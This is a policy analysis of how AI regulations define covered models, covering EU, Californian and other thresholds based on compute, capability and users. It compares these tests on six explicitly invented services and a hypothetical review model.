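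On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement but still told companies to label under-tested or unreliable models. The vague wording did much less harm in this version because a company in doubt could label every model. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. The withdrawal took only two weeks, but a government can withdraw an advisory more easily than it can repeal a licensing statute, so a law with the same wording might have lasted much longer.

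### Criteria for choosing a threshold

A precise threshold avoids India's problem, provided it measures something useful. Bommasani and colleagues compare possible thresholds by when a company can determine the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies these criteria to their four families of properties, and the last column gives their conclusions.

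| Property | When the company knows | Measurement | Outside check | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as head count | At any time | Easy | Usually possible from company records | Generally undesirable if generic |
| Cost, such as training compute | Before training | Fairly well-established methods | Possible for those who run or monitor the computers | Not to be used alone |
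| Model, such as hacking skill | After training | Experts still disagree on which tests to trust | Possible by repeating the tests | Promising, with practical problems |
| Impact, such as number of users | After release | Developers of open models may not know | May need separate market monitoring | Promising, with practical problems |

They object to developer thresholds because small organisations can build very influential models. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and add that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by head count. A generic size test can also bring in large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California's SB 53, enacted a few months after their report, partly avoids both problems because revenue only matters once a company has trained a model above 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's test of AI spending is closer still to what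 they recommend because it measures something specific to the industry.

Bommasani and colleagues agree with an earlier paper by Nelson and others that a single threshold metric is inadequate for AI, because laws have different purposes and no property suits them all. They also point out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides companies into two groups. A model at 1.01 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.99 × 10^26. A legislature can soften this by increasing the duties in several small steps, but each step adds another threshold that companies can plan around.

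### Who can change the definition

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for changes to both the metric and its threshold. Raising a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 doesn't help if compute is no longer a good sign of capability.

The EU comes fairly close to this advice. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty, though the words "when necessary" leave the Commission considerable freedom over when to act. Article 52 also lets the Commission update the criteria in Annex XIII, which officials use to designate models below the compute threshold. The Commission can therefore give more weight to capability over time, but removing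 the compute presumption would probably need new legislation, since the text refers to amending thresholds and supplementing indicators.

California's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Department of Technology must consider recent evidence, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Its first recommendations to the state legislature are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

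Legislators had considered a stronger power for SB 1047, which was vetoed. The California State Assembly's analysis describes proposed amendments that would have let a new agency update the definition of a "covered model" from 2027.

An agency can react faster than a legislature, but companies are then less certain where the threshold will be. A developer might start a training run below the threshold and be above a new one before the run ends. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying each change only to runs that start at least six months later. At the recent rate of growth, the compute used to train the most advanced models would double during that delay, which seems acceptable given that developers would know the rules before renting chips.

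### Six services under every test

The six services below are invented. They make it possible to compare the tests on the same facts.

- **A** is a search-enabled assistant. Its company trained the underlying model with 2 × 10^26 operations, has revenue of $10 billion a year and serves 100 million people in the EU each month, all of whom get answers based on web searches.
- **B** is a start-up that hosts another company's open-weight model without modifying it and sells access to the public. The model took 4 × 10^25 operations and the developer had already released it in the EU.
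- **C** is a distilled model open to the public, with 1.3 × 10^24 operations behind it. Writing private training text took 10^24 of these, and training the model itself took 3 × 10^23. With a large reasoning budget, it comes close to the best models.
- **D** is an accounting agent that calls A's model through an API.
- **E** is a weather model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations, which can only make forecasts.
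- **F** is A's model without its cyber safeguards, which A's company offers to a few vetted security firms.

Small companies offer B, C, D and E, which have few users in the EU. A, D and F use the same underlying model, which can break into a test network, but A's safeguards block hacking requests, including those sent through D. B's model fails the hacking test and is more than a year behind the best models. Nobody sells any of the services for a use on the EU's high-risk list.

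"Yes" means the test puts duties on the company running the service. "Upstream" means the test covers the model but puts the duties on the company that developed it.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations (EU) | Yes | Upstream | No, unless designated | Upstream | No | Yes |
| More than 10^26 operations (US states) | Yes | No | No | Upstream | No | Yes |
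| General-purpose model (EU) | Yes | Upstream | Yes | Upstream | No | Yes |
| Search engine with 45 million users (EU) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Capacity to influence public opinion (China, if offered there) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably not |
| Companion chatbot (California) | Likely | Likely | Likely | No | No | Probably not |
| Declared high-risk purpose (EU) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
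| No more than a year behind the best model | Yes | No | With long reasoning | Upstream | No | Yes |
| Hacking test without safeguards | Yes | No | With long reasoning | Upstream | No | Yes |
| Hacking test of the service as sold | No | No | With long reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Official names the model in a letter | If named | If named | If named | Upstream, if named | If named | If named |
| Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million (California) | Yes | No | No | Upstream | No | Yes |

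### Why the tests disagree

The tests mostly agree about the largest service, A, and the narrowest, E. Nine of the twelve cover A or are likely to, and none covers E unless an official names it. E exceeds the 10^23 operations in the European Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, but the criterion also requires certain kinds of output, which a weather model doesn't produce. A law with the same threshold but no output condition would have covered E by mistake.

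A and F have the same weights, so tests of compute, generality and company size can't distinguish them. The DSA covers A because of its search function and its 100 million users. The test of whether the service as sold can be used for hacking covers only F, because only F's customers have access to that dangerous ability. Both results are reasonable, because the two services need different precautions. The company has to prevent small errors in A from reaching many people, and it has to choose F's customers carefully and stop them from passing on their access.

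Which rules apply to B depends partly on the compute threshold and partly on who counts as the developer. Training the model B uses took four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than half the American threshold. Even if training had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, the state laws would place no duties on B because it didn't train the model, although B is the company that can switch the service off.

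C produces the widest disagreement. Its compute is about an eighth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a seventieth of the American one, yet it performs almost as well as models far above both. If the same company had trained a larger model and produced C from it, C would probably count as general-purpose because the larger model did. The guidelines treat smaller variants this way, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This treatment doesn't settle whether C belongs in the systemic-risk class.

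The Commission could designate C, but it would have to notice the model first. One of its criteria in Annex XIII is a model's reach in the EU market, and a high impact is presumed once a model has 10,000 registered business users. If C had 12,000 such customers, officials would have a reason to look at it and one factor in favour of designation. If it had only fifty, they would find it much harder to spot, even if it were just as capable.

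Capability tests cover C only if the testers allow it enough time. Suppose it breaks into the test network in 3 of 20 attempts when each attempt lasts a minute, and in 12 of 20 when each lasts an hour. With a cut-off of ten successes, the hour-long test would cover C and the one-minute test would not. A regulator could test C at the longest time limit the host sells, but the host might raise that limit the following week, and someone who stole the weights could set any limit.

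D's answers mostly follow from A's. That makes sense for hacking, because the ability belongs to A's model and A's company controls the safeguards. But an accounting agent can also do harm without any unusual ability. If it can pay invoices, it might send $80,000 to a fraudster who has copied a supplier's letterhead. A's company may know nothing about the client's payment limits, and no test in the table covers the risk of wrongful payments. A lawmaker could cover it with a rule for all agents authorized to make payments, including those built on much weaker models.

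The row for declared high-risk purposes has no "Yes", but D's answer would change if its company began advertising the agent for a listed use, even if the model stayed the same.

### A compute filter followed by a review

Whether an answer in the table counts as an error depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to control models that can break into computer networks, the law should cover A, C and F but not B and E, and it can reach D's model through A's company. A threshold of 10^26 misses C, and lowering it to 10^25 still misses C and adds B's model, which can't hack.

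A lawmaker could combine the two kinds of test, using compute to choose which models to examine and a hacking test to decide which ones to cover. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this role for compute, if lawmakers use it at all. With a filter of 10^25, officials would examine the model behind A and F and the model that B hosts, but not C. After the hacking test, they would exempt B's model.

This follows from joining the conditions with "and". When a model has to meet two conditions, the second can exclude models that the first included by mistake, but it can't add any that the first missed. Joining them with "or" has the opposite effect, since a model that fails one condition can still be covered by meeting the other, but more harmless models are covered too.

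In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 40 are dangerous. One hundred models exceed the compute filter's threshold, including 30 of the dangerous ones. The review identifies 80% of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| Design | Models reviewed | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
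| Capability review of every model | 1,000 | 32 | 8 | 96 |
| Compute filter, then review | 100 | 24 | 16 | 7 |
| The same, plus 25 smaller models chosen after alerts | 125 | 28 | 12 | 9 |

Adding the review reduces the number of harmless models covered from 70 to 7, but it also exempts six dangerous models that the compute filter alone would have covered. Reviewing every model finds more of the dangerous ones but costs ten times as much as reviewing only the 100 above the filter. It also covers more harmless models than any other design, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes across 960 harmless models.

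The last row assumes that researchers or users alert officials to 25 smaller models, five of them dangerous. The review catches four of the five. C could be one of those four if someone outside the company noticed what it can do when it runs for an hour.

These results depend on the invented error rates, and a real regulator wouldn't know how many dangerous models it had missed. The direction of the changes is more reliable than the totals. A stricter review releases more of the harmless models and, unless the testing also improves, more of the dangerous ones.

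### Who has to prove what

The review need not release all six dangerous models, because officials can decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. In the EU, the provider bears the burden of proof above 10^25 operations, and the European Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. Two days of testing that found nothing alarming would therefore be weak grounds for release.

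This arrangement keeps more models in scope, both dangerous and harmless. Because B's host is not the provider, it would depend on the original developer to file the argument for the model, and that developer may see little benefit in paying for evidence for a model it gives away.

Below the compute threshold, the Commission has to justify a designation, and the duties start only once it informs the provider. That removes much of the unfairness of applying a standard to past conduct, because C's company would not have broken the law before the Commission informed it. The delay also means C could be on the market for months without the duties that apply from the start to a larger model with the same abilities.

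Lowering the compute filter to 10^24 operations would bring C under review sooner, without the need for an alert. But it would also bring in many ordinary models, and a better distillation method might soon produce an equally capable model with 5 × 10^23 operations. Officials could instead add a second trigger that doesn't depend on training, such as a review of any model that a host offers with more than a set amount of reasoning time, though the host would then have a reason to sell slightly less than that amount.

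### Different tests for different duties

A law could use a different test for each duty. It could use compute for a notice before training, a hacking test for the protection of the weights, the number of users for yearly audits, and the power to make payments for duties on agents like D. A's company would then have the first three duties, C's company the second, and D's the last. An error in one test would affect only the duty tied to it, so a mistaken user count couldn't release A's company from protecting its weights.

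The drawback is that companies have to follow four definitions, perhaps from different authorities, which A's company can afford more easily than C's. Separate tests can also miss problems that arise when services are used together. D's agent might receive a forged invoice that A's model would have flagged as suspicious, but only if D had passed on the supplier's earlier letters. Each company could meet its own duties while neither was responsible for the information they failed to share.

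If the law requires a licence before launch, a filter also delays developers. In the example with 1,000 models, all 100 developers above the compute threshold could not launch until the review ended, including the 63 whose models officials would correctly clear. Those 63 would lose little time if the law let developers launch after filing a notice and imposed further duties only on models that failed the review. But the public could then use the 24 dangerous models that the review identifies while officials were still testing them, unless the law held back a smaller group, such as models whose developers' own tests had already shown they could break into networks.
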